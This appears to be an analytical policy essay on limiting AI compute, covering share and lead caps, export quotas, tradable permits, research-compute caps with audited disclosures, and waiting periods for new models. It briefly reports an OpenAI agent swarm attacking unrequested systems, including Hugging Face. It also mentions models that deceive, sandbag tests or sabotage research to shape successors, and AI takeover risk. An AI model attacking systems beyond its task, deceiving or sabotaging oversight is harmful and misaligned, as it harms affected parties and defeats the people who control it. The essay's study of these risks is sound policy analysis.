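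The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, had already argued that whether frontier AI rules apply should depend more on the company than on any one model. It suggested covering companies whose annual spending on AI research and development or on compute reaches a fixed amount. More companies cross a fixed threshold as the industry grows, whereas no more than 19 companies can ever hold over 5% of computing power each. A company could also double its chips and still fall below a share threshold if everyone else tripled theirs.

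### Whose chips, and a share of what

If the 5% threshold applied to chips owned, regulators would supervise Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and probably Oracle, while OpenAI and Anthropic would escape supervision almost entirely. If it applied to chips used, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would be above it, and Oracle, which mostly rents its chips out, would be below it.

When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* dataset counts them as the cloud company's. That suits a study of ownership, but a share cap that counted chips the same way would let a developer rent as many as it liked. If the cap counted only users, a cloud company could accumulate half the world's chips, rent them out and later take them back for its own research. A regulator could cap owners and users separately, counting each rented chip towards both its owner's limit and its user's.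 Owners' and users' shares would together exceed 100%, but this wouldn't matter because each share would be measured against its own cap.

A single contract can shift a large amount of compute from one user to another without anyone buying or moving a chip. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of one SpaceXAI data centre and all of another, Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 accounted for 1.5% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. Based on the December 2025 estimates, its transfer would raise Anthropic's share from 6.0% to 7.5% and halve SpaceXAI's to about 1.6%.

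**Models on other companies' servers.** Microsoft, Amazon and Google also sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their own cloud services. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether this computing power should count towards the developer's total, as the developer earns money from it but gets a smaller share of the revenue. Epoch AI estimates that including it might raise OpenAI's total by about 25%, and by 50% at most. A 25% increase would raise OpenAI's share of all chips sold from 8.7% to 10.9%. The case for leaving it out of a limit meant to slow self-improvement is fairly strong, because OpenAI does not control those chips and cannot switch them to research.

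**Affiliates and joint ventures.** Without a rule on affiliates, a company with 12% of computing power could split into three companies with 4% each. With a broad rule, regulators might add Anthropic's chips to those of Google and Amazon, which have invested in it and rent chips to it. Some data centres also have several owners, as Meta's planned Hyperion site will when outside investors share ownership. Under a test based on control, regulators would attribute chips to whoever can decide what they run. This would track the danger more closely, but regulators would have to read the contracts.

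Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, or on 16-bit numbers for chips that can't handle 8-bit. By that measure, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100s. Real performance also depends on memory, networking and software, so two companies with equal shares on paper may get quite different amounts of work done. This matters especially for China, where Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of rated computing power.

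Jensen mentioned measuring a holder's share against American or global compute, and the choice affects who would exceed the threshold. Epoch AI found that the United States contained about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters in May 2025. If the same held for all AI chips, 5% of American compute would be about 750,000 H100-equivalents, and 5% of global compute would be a million. Meta's AI laboratory, with 996,000, would be just below the global threshold but, if all its chips were in the United States, well above the American one. If the total included only the compute of the five leading developers, each of them would hold 10% or more.

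The total also depends on which chips matter for AI. Aarne and Petrie, who have proposed agreements between states, think a regulator could probably exempt consumer graphics cards. The regulator would also have to decide whether to count chips that have not yet been installed. Counting them may put a company over the cap months before it can use them, but excluding them would let it stockpile chips.

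A cap on one company's share of AI compute must specify how often that share is measured, because it can change quickly. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so a company that started the year with a 15% share and bought nothing would have finished with about 5%. Large data centres add capacity in big blocks. A site with a million H100-equivalents, the size Cursor gives for Colossus 2, equals 5% of all AI compute sold by the end of 2025. A regulator that checked once a year would miss months in which a company was over the cap. Daily checks would penalise a company for opening a building a week before its rivals opened theirs. Averaging the share over several quarters would avoid that penalty, but the regulator would be slower to react.

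These caps would not work without compulsory disclosure. Epoch AI relies partly on analysts' estimates to divide Nvidia's sales among the hyperscalers. Its 90% confidence interval for Google DeepMind runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or from 5% to nearly 13% of all chips sold. These estimates are good enough to show that compute is concentrated, but too imprecise to be a fair basis for ordering a company to sell chips.

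### What a hard cap would do to the market

If no company may hold more than 5% of the world's AI compute, at least 20 companies must share it. The five hyperscalers could keep 25% between them, so they would have to transfer 46% of the world's total, more than 9 million H100-equivalents, to other companies. At least 15 other companies would have to hold the remaining 75%, and more if any of them held less than 5%.

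Suppose the hyperscalers could not find buyers and switched chips off instead. The other holders have about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. The total would have to shrink from 20 million to 7.7 million for these to make up 75% of it, leaving each hyperscaler with about 390,000. But SpaceXAI, with more than 600,000, would then be above 5% and have to cut back too, which would reduce the total again. A percentage cap therefore works far better if companies sell their excess chips than if they shut them down.

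A company can break the cap without buying any chips, because its share rises if a large rival goes bankrupt and scraps its own. American banking law offers one way around this. It bars a bank from buying another if the merged bank would hold more than 10% of the country's deposits, but allows a bank to pass 10% through its own growth. The same rule for compute would be easier to obey, but it would do little to limit companies that buy more chips, which is how the largest holders have grown.

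A cap on a developer's lead can be applied without knowing the world's total computing power, because it only compares the developer with a rival. If the limit were twice the compute of the next-largest developer, all five developers in Epoch AI's estimates would have complied in December 2025. OpenAI had 1.1 times as much as Google DeepMind, and the largest gap between consecutive developers in the ranking was Meta's 1.6-fold lead over SpaceXAI. But if each of five developers had twice as much as the next, all would comply even though the largest had 16 times as much as the smallest.

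Lead caps are also more sensitive to a rival's decisions. In the December figures, Anthropic had 1.9 times as much compute as SpaceXAI. The Colossus 1 deal would have raised the ratio to 4.7 because it moved chips from SpaceXAI to Anthropic. If Anthropic had been capped at twice SpaceXAI's compute, SpaceXAI's decision to rent out the site would have forced Anthropic to give up more chips than it gained. A rival that wanted to hurt the leader could also let its own capacity decline. Regulators could prevent this by comparing the leader with its rival's highest past level, but the cap would then not tighten if the rival really did fall behind.

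Waiting for a slower rival would be expensive. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre one year late would cost its owner more than $500 million over the centre's lifetime, or more than 5% of its total value. At that rate, a leader with a gigawatt of finished but idle capacity would lose more than $5 billion for each year its rival waited for a grid connection.

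### Quotas by country

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025, is the closest a government has come to rationing compute by share. It let companies send chips to 18 close allies with few restrictions, kept China and other countries under arms embargoes largely cut off, and set quotas for most of the rest of the world.

For most countries in that middle group, the quota was 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the quota was enough for roughly 50,000 of them. Small orders did not count toward the quota, and a government that signed a technology security agreement with the United States could get a larger one.

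Large companies could apply for an authorisation that exempted them from the country quotas but limited how they distributed their own chips. Authorised companies had to keep at least 75% of their AI compute in the United States and the allied countries, and could place no more than 7% in any one other country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with 4 million H100-equivalents could therefore have put up to 280,000 in one middle-group country, more than five times that country's ordinary quota. Its total outside the United States and the allied countries could be no more than a million.

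These percentages restricted where a company could put its chips but not its share of the world total, so a company that owned every AI chip on Earth could have complied. The United States also placed no quota on itself. The rule was meant to preserve a lead rather than limit one, but a lead cap would require much the same work of counting chips by owner and location.

The government announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, so nobody knows how well the quotas would have worked. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among the countries with quotas, and Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* includes the complaint that a "regulated number" was harsh on them. The Carnegie Endowment ranks the Emirates and the United States as the most attractive places to build data centres, largely because big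 projects move fastest there. A geographic quota most restricts countries like the Emirates, which can build quickly but are not close enough allies to be exempt.

### Guarantees between rival states

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider agreements in which rival states would all accept limits, so that fear of a runaway lead does not drive any of them to attack first or take dangerous shortcuts. A balance of power guarantee is a commitment that no state in a group will get too far ahead of the others in overall AI capability. Many versions would rely on security processors attached to AI chips to prove what the chips had run or to block forbidden uses.

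The simplest version caps the inputs to each model, such as its size, its training data or its total FLOP. Every state would have the same limits, so none could gain an advantage by scaling up more than the others. As with any cap on training runs, a state with more chips could still use the surplus for automated research, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could also cap the total compute in their data centres. This would not need special processors, because inspectors could track chips through the supply chain.

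States could instead limit what their models can do, as measured by tests. That would account for gains from better algorithms, but only if no developer could make a model look weaker than it is, and Aarne and Petrie consider such tests technically difficult. A state with more chips could also gain an economic or military advantage by running more copies of an equally capable model.

Other versions try to give the leader's rivals a share of the benefits or some power over the leader, without capping its chips. The leader might have to sell access to its best models at a market price. Buyers could run the models privately on their own chips, with protections that stopped them from copying the weights. Alternatively, each bloc could have the power to disable much of the others' AI compute or to block new kinds of training run. Aarne and Petrie expect states to use such a veto rarely, but think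 it would help lagging states negotiate for a slowdown or for shared technology. A more ambitious arrangement would move all frontier development into one international project.

They also consider freezing military forces at roughly their present size, for example by banning a massive build-up of drones. This would help if a state needed new weapons to turn better AI into power, but much less if cyberattacks, better strategy or persuasion were enough.

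This would be a lot to ask of the leading state, which might prefer what Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee. It would keep developing AI but promise not to build anything that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. Lagging states have good reason to distrust that offer. Nobody can list in advance all the technologies that might defeat a deterrent, and by the time an unexpected one appeared, lagging states would have lost most of their bargaining power. Aarne and Petrie think these states might do better to push for a balance of power guarantee early on.

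Negotiators would also have to agree on the starting ratio. The five hyperscalers own about 14 times as much compute as all Chinese companies, but Epoch AI's May 2025 figures on where GPU clusters are located put 15% in China and imply an American lead of about five to one. The two estimates use different data and dates, and American companies also build clusters abroad. To meet a twofold cap by either estimate, the United States would have to give up most of its chips or let China acquire millions more, which American export controls are meant to prevent.

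### Capping growth and trading permits

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. It describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan would cap the growth of the world's total compute, with tradable permits.

Tradable permit schemes already exist for pollution. For computing power, an authority would decide how much the world's stock could grow each year and issue a permit for each additional H100-equivalent. Companies would need permits to install new chips and could sell any they didn't need, so trading would determine how much each company could add.

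The distribution of computing power could still become more unequal. If the authority lets a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents grow by half, a company that starts with 5 million and buys all 10 million new permits would raise its share from 25% to 50%. If the authority instead hands out permits in proportion to existing holdings and nobody trades, every holder's share stays the same. The allocation method would also determine who profits from the scheme.

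A permit system could, however, repair a weakness of the share cap by giving each company a constant limit. If no company may hold more than 25% of the permits, and the authority has issued 30 million, each company's limit is 7.5 million. This does not change when a rival goes bankrupt or turns off its chips, because the rival's permits still exist and someone else can buy them. Companies would therefore know their limits before they started to build. Jensen's idea of a position limit fits this market better than today's because permits, unlike data centres, are easy to sell.

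The cap would do little if the authority let total computing power grow almost as fast as companies wanted. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement describes Plan A as combining many new data centres with attempts to stop algorithmic progress, and contrasts it with a variant that would heavily restrict the supply of compute. The commenter thinks this variant could by itself gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, but gives no calculation for that range.

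### How large a lead would be decisive

No one has justified a particular ratio at which a lead in compute becomes decisive. Jensen gave 5% as an example. Aarne and Petrie name no ratio and expect states to have trouble agreeing on one. The percentages in the AI Diffusion Rule governed where chips were located and were unrelated to any threshold for military dominance.

There may be no ratio of compute between rival developers that keeps one from pulling far ahead. In Chan and colleagues' illustrative model, a 4.5-month head start put one developer about 30 times ahead of a rival with equal compute.

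A simple calculation suggests what a lead cap could do. Suppose that the follower's software doubles in efficiency every year, and that the speed of software progress rises with the square root of compute. A leader with R times the follower's compute then gets √R doublings a year, and after t years its lead in effective compute is:

lead = R × 2^((√R − 1) × t)

With four times the compute, the leader has a tenfold lead in effective compute after 1.3 years. With twice the compute it takes 5.6 years, and with 1.25 times the compute about 25 years. On these assumptions any lead in hardware eventually produces one that large, so the cap determines how long that takes. The square root is only an assumption. If each doubling came faster than the last, the leader would need less time, and if the follower could copy the leader's software, the gap might never become so large. Nobody knows whether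 a tenfold lead would be enough to defeat a rival.

The calculation also assumes that both sides devote the same fraction of their compute to research, but these fractions can differ. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after putting a larger share into research the year before. A company with 30% of the world's compute that used 19% of it for research would devote 5.7% of the world's compute to research. A company with only 20% of the world's compute that used 64% of it for research would devote 12.8%, more than twice as much.

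A 25% cap on holdings would restrict only the first company. If it sold its excess chips to the second and each kept using the same share of its chips for research, the first company's research would fall to 4.75% of the world's compute and the second's would rise to 16%. The cap would widen the lead of the company already doing more to improve AI. To guarantee that neither company devoted more than 5.7% of the world's compute to research, regulators would have to cap holdings at 5.7%, because either could switch all its chips to research. At least 18 companies would then have to share the world's compute.

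## Capping the computing power spent on AI research

A cap on research compute avoids this problem because it limits the research itself. If each company could use at most 15% of its compute for research, a company with 30% of the world's compute could keep all of it but use only 4.5% of the world's compute for research. A company with 20% could use only 3%, even if it would rather do research than sell access to its models.

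Capping the computing power spent on AI research is one form of "pacing", which *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) defines as intervening to delay when AI reaches a given level of capability. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained that no one knew what pacing would mean in practice. Larsen and Dean, of the AI Futures Project, had published a detailed proposal the day before. They would first make companies report how they use their compute and have outsiders check the reports, then cap the share used to make AI more capable.

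### Reporting how a company uses its chips

Larsen and Dean call these reports verified compute allocation disclosures. To produce one, a company logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and who started the job. For a research job, the company also keeps the code, the datasets and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. When a model answers customers or staff, the log records which model ran, how many tokens it processed and whether the output later went into training.

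The company converts all its chip-hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. People and AI classifiers then sort its computing jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to help with any of this. The company also estimates its idle compute, such as spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

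The company then publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its conversion rates between chips and an estimate of its error. It also describes about 30 projects that it has not counted as capabilities work. It picks these at random, giving projects that use more compute a higher chance of selection.

An independent auditor checks the report. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish it where false statements carry penalties, first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial disclosures. They expect chief executives and boards would then want to check the figures themselves.

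Their example shows how one company might divide its compute before and after a reallocation:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that does not make AI more capable | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the company's capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%. The company would have to cut further to meet the 15% cap in Larsen and Dean's forecast. Of the 46 percentage points that leave capabilities work, 32 go to customers, so the company could earn money from most of the chips it reassigned. This makes the cap cheaper to obey than an order to switch those chips off.

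### A delay of about a year

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They use a growth model to convert the loss of research compute into a delay, and they expect an intelligence explosion soon if nobody intervenes. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Dean, all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

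A simpler calculation gives a sense of the scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress depends on research labour, human or automated, and on research compute:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Cutting the capabilities share from 66% to 15% leaves research with 23% of the compute it had. If labour stayed the same, software would improve at about half its earlier speed. But the cap also covers the chips that automated researchers run on, so labour would fall too. If AI did all the research and the company cut its automated workforce in proportion, software would improve at 23% of its earlier speed. If an intelligence explosion was nine months away, the cap would delay it by about eight months in the first case and two and a half years in the second.

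Both figures ignore growth in the company's total compute. If the total tripled every year, as the world's stock roughly did in 2025, 15% of it would amount to as many chips after about 16 months as 66% did at the start. Research would still have far less compute than without the cap, but more than it had when the cap began. A regulator could prevent this growth by lowering the percentage over time or by capping the amount of research compute instead of its share.

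Tadepalli mainly tries to explain why Anthropic's progress has sped up. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. But when AI helps researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. After allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, which strengthens the case for restricting research compute.

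Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the time to set up a more durable arrangement, such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A or the halt that MIRI proposes. They also say they published quickly because the matter was urgent, and that they are not very confident in any one detail.

### Research that serves both safety and capability

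Larsen and Dean count a project as capabilities work if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also makes AI safer. A lot of safety research does both. For example, a successful method from Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors would help people control models that outperform them, but it would also help a company build such models. The experiment would therefore probably count towards the cap.

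Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that a regulator could count everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity, a definition no company could escape by relabelling its projects. Westover and Sheffield still exempt some work, partly so that companies can put their remaining compute into safety. They also want companies to keep selling access to their models, because this spreads power and shows outsiders what the models can do.

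In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield would rather restrict harmless work than exempt work that speeds up AI. They ignore activities that need very little compute, since these hardly affect the total. They would also drop the exemptions for narrow safety research and narrow product development if auditors found them too hard to apply.

Under a strict definition, safety research with some benefit for capabilities has to compete for the same 15% as research with no benefit for safety, and a company trying to keep up with its rivals might cut the safety research first. A loose definition would give companies a reason to present ordinary capabilities research as safety research. The strict definition is better for a cap meant to slow development, but a regulator might have to combine it with a minimum share for safety research.

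The random sample of 30 projects would help catch mislabelling. If mislabelled projects used 10% of the compute in the category, the sample would miss all of them only about 4% of the time. If they used 1%, it would miss them 74% of the time, though a company that kept doing this would face a new sample every two weeks. This assumes that the company describes its projects honestly and readers can recognise capabilities research from a description.

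A regulator could also expand safety research without taking compute from capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Taking compute from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes the world to each level of capability for longer and delays better services for customers. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Gan finds that it is better to take compute from customers when their services would improve greatly by the end of this period of rapid progress.

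In one of Gan's scenarios, development at full speed leads to catastrophe with a probability of 75%. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers this to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point. But Gan's regulator sets a deadline for every capability, so the model does not cover a slowdown of many years. Its results support giving safety more of the freed compute more strongly than they support leaving capabilities research alone. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers gain 32 percentage points and research outside the cap gains only 7.

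### Customer data, outside research and audit errors

Companies can train new models on their customers' conversations, either directly or after paraphrasing them. Larsen and Dean therefore count the compute that produced those conversations as capabilities compute. Otherwise a company could produce training data while reporting the work as customer service. A company would be more tempted to do this under a cap, because in their example customer use rises from about a fifth of the company's compute to half. Some customers also have agreements that stop the company from keeping their conversations, so an auditor cannot read them to check their purpose.

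A company's own logs also leave out research that happens elsewhere. The company could pay another firm to do the work, or a start-up could use the company's model for AI research and pass on the results. Lifland divides the auditor's job into checking that the known chips do what the company reports and checking that the company has no others. Larsen and Dean recommend that each report state that no such outside research took place, so that a company that did it would also have made a false statement.

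Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then, though the auditing system is so far only a proposal. If this means 6% of the company's total compute, a company under a 15% cap could report 15% and use 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. Under a 5% cap, the same error would let it use more than twice its limit, so a tighter cap requires a more accurate audit.

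### Waiting periods for new models

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, favours a different kind of limit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for each frontier model with significantly greater capabilities. During that time, the company that built the model could not use it to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially.

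Amodei wants to separate ordinary uses of AI in development, such as writing code to filter data, from recursive self-improvement without human intervention or understanding. He believes AI is not yet capable of such self-improvement but may be soon, and that any company that allowed it would be acting dangerously.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and may lengthen it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei said that even a limited delay would stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

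While a company waits, it can keep doing research with its older models, so the effect of the wait depends on how often the company finishes new ones. If it finishes one every six months, a 14-day wait keeps its best model out of research 8% of the time. If it finishes one every month, the same wait does so almost half the time. With a 60-day wait and a new model every month, the newest model it could use for research would always be about two generations behind. A waiting period therefore slows development most once automated research has become very fast.

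A compute cap immediately reduces experiments, training and the number of automated researchers, whether or not the company has a new model. But it lets the company use a new model to work on its successor the day the new model is finished, as long as the work fits within the cap. A waiting period prevents that, but lets the company use all its chips for research with older models. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally use both, but would push for one if it proved much easier to get adopted.

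A longer wait could also give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would slow progress and delay the point at which a model was capable enough to sabotage AI research or shape its successor to serve its own aims.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that Amodei's proposal would have a much smaller effect. In the AI Futures Project's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delays them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

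These estimates are very uncertain, and the one for the longer wait is generous because it assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei would apply the rule only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might be able to improve its model in steps too small to trigger a wait.

Auditors would need compute disclosures to enforce a waiting period too. To confirm that a company was not using its newest model for research, they would have to know what was running on all of its chips and whether anyone outside the company was using the model on its behalf.

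California legislators are already considering a bill that would combine the two limits. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill was introduced on 8 December 2026 and would impose a research-compute cap and a waiting period on the largest developers from April 2027. It does not yet specify the cap's percentage or the length of the wait.

Lifland and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it and say that, on a quite optimistic estimate, it might gain a year or so. Their main objection is that both limits exempt models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Algorithms are improving so quickly that a new model below that size can probably outperform the larger, older models that the bill would allow after a wait of several months. A company could therefore use small new models for its research and lose little.

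### Pacing or stopping

Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei says that no safety incident prompted the delay and that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic used the time to move staff into security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

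*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

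Amodei's comparison shows how much of a lead Anthropic might give up, which is different from how much time the world gains. While pre-training is paused, researchers can keep improving their algorithms and use the improvements in the run that starts in January. Lifland calls this stock of unused improvements a software overhang. It can cause a burst of progress when training resumes, and other developers may steal or copy the improvements in the meantime. Anthropic is reducing the overhang somewhat by moving more than 100 staff, including several senior capabilities leads, to safety-related work.

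The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Anthropic will build six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point where it can no longer stop its AI. Six waits would gain the company 84 days if nothing advanced during them. He thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate, and research with older models would continue during the waits, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

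Häggström also objects to Anthropic's refusal to adopt the longer waits unless its rivals do. He wants Anthropic to stop, and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down. He says a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can act as agents and can deceive, so researchers can now study what goes wrong. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent the time on alignment, the work of making AI behave as people intend.

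Two developments in 2026 convinced Amodei. AI had been drastically speeding up its own development since about the summer. A swarm of OpenAI agents had also attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet.

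In his second essay, Amodei nevertheless calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if he came to doubt that it could be built safely. He also argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, because they copy whatever attracts good staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei offers little argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks acceptable. If Anthropic's own practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, getting others to copy them does little to make up for speeding up the race.

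The think tank IFP would slow development only when risks became too high. Regulators would set risk thresholds for automated AI research, and companies would move resources to other work once they crossed one. Society would keep the benefits of rapid progress, such as new medical treatments, for as long as the risks stayed low. Unlike a fixed cap on research compute, this approach requires someone to judge when a company has crossed a threshold, and Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to prevent disputes over that judgement.

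Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is over how much time safety research needs. He does not think researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

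## Whether better software would defeat a hardware cap

Under a cap on chips or FLOP, researchers can still find ways to do more with each operation. As software improves, the same cap allows more capable models, and may eventually allow the models that governments adopted it to prevent. Some researchers argue that AI could improve its own software fast enough to cause an intelligence explosion on chips that companies already own.

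### How a fixed cap erodes

Better software weakens a cap because it raises effective compute, the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less computation a developer needs to reach a given capability than in a reference year. If efficiency doubles, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a model as good as one that used to take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

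Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and governments ban training runs above 10²⁴. Developers can reach that capability legally once efficiency has risen a hundredfold, which takes about 4.2 years if efficiency triples each year and about 2.1 years if it increases ninefold each year. A model like Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, could be trained within the cap after 5.7 years at the slower rate and 2.8 years at the faster one.

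A hardware cap slows development even if better software gradually weakens it. Without a cap, a developer that used five times as much training compute each year and tripled its efficiency would increase its effective compute 15-fold a year, reaching a hundredfold gain in 1.7 years. If physical compute were frozen and software kept improving at the same rate, that gain would take about 4.2 years, or two and a half years longer. Software might improve more slowly under the cap, because research needs compute, or it might improve faster if AI took over the research.

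Better software similarly weakens limits on the number of chips. If each automated researcher needed half as much compute, OpenAI's chips could supply 40 million researcher-days of work each day, instead of the 20 million that Chan and colleagues estimated.

### How fast algorithms improve

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed hundreds of published models and estimated that the efficiency of pre-training rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a more recent example. The computation needed to match GPT-2's error on its training task fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They also collect other estimates, which imply very different lifetimes for a fixed cap:

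| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Time for a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.5× | 11.4 years |
| Pre-training, frontier scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.5× | 5.0 years |
| Pre-training (Ho and colleagues) | 3× | 4.2 years |
| Whole training process, 2025 estimate | 3.5× | 3.7 years |
| Whole training process, 2026 estimate | 10× | 2.0 years |

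The estimates differ partly because some leave out post-training, where companies have recently made much of their progress. They also depend on how much compute went into each model, which outsiders can only guess for many models released since 2024.

The two lowest figures come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) question whether algorithmic progress has a single rate. They trained small language models, changed one feature at a time and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same error. Most changes saved less than half the computation. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

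They then compared the LSTM, a neural network design that was common before 2017, with the Transformer, which most language models now use. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from about eightfold at the easier of two error targets to 29-fold at the harder one. Extrapolating the trend, they estimated an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets. At 2023 budgets, an early version of the Transformer would already have had a 352-fold advantage.

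Some of the measured progress came from running the same algorithms with more compute, so a developer whose compute was capped would not have gained that part. At a constant 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the improvements to the Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues count add up to roughly tenfold, with 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and data and 2.6-fold from everything else. Over the six years from 2017 to 2023, that is about 1.5-fold a year. Including their highest figures for better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises the rate to about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gain takes about seven years.

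Ho and colleagues tested for this kind of scale dependence and found it negligible, but they relied on models whose compute grew year after year, which makes it hard to separate better algorithms from larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues separated the two by experiment, but their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, and they had to extrapolate across several orders of magnitude in compute. Their study also stops in 2023 and excludes reinforcement learning and reasoning models. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, at a higher cost per answer. So 1.5-fold a year is probably too low for current methods, while tenfold a year may be too high for a developer whose compute has stopped growing.

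Progress may also come in jumps. Switching to an architecture that is 77 times more efficient would equal almost four years of progress at a threefold annual rate. A government that had expected its cap to weaken steadily could find it obsolete soon after such an architecture was invented.

### Self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips

The estimates above describe research that people mostly did themselves. If AI does the research, better software also produces more researchers. A simple growth model, in which AI does all the work and the number of chips never changes, shows when that would make progress accelerate.

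1. The company doubles the efficiency of its software, so the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers.
2. The easiest improvements are now gone, so the next doubling takes more work than the last, perhaps 1.5 times as much.
3. Twice as many researchers do 1.5 times as much work in three-quarters of the time.
4. The workforce doubles again, and the following doubling takes three-quarters as long as that one.

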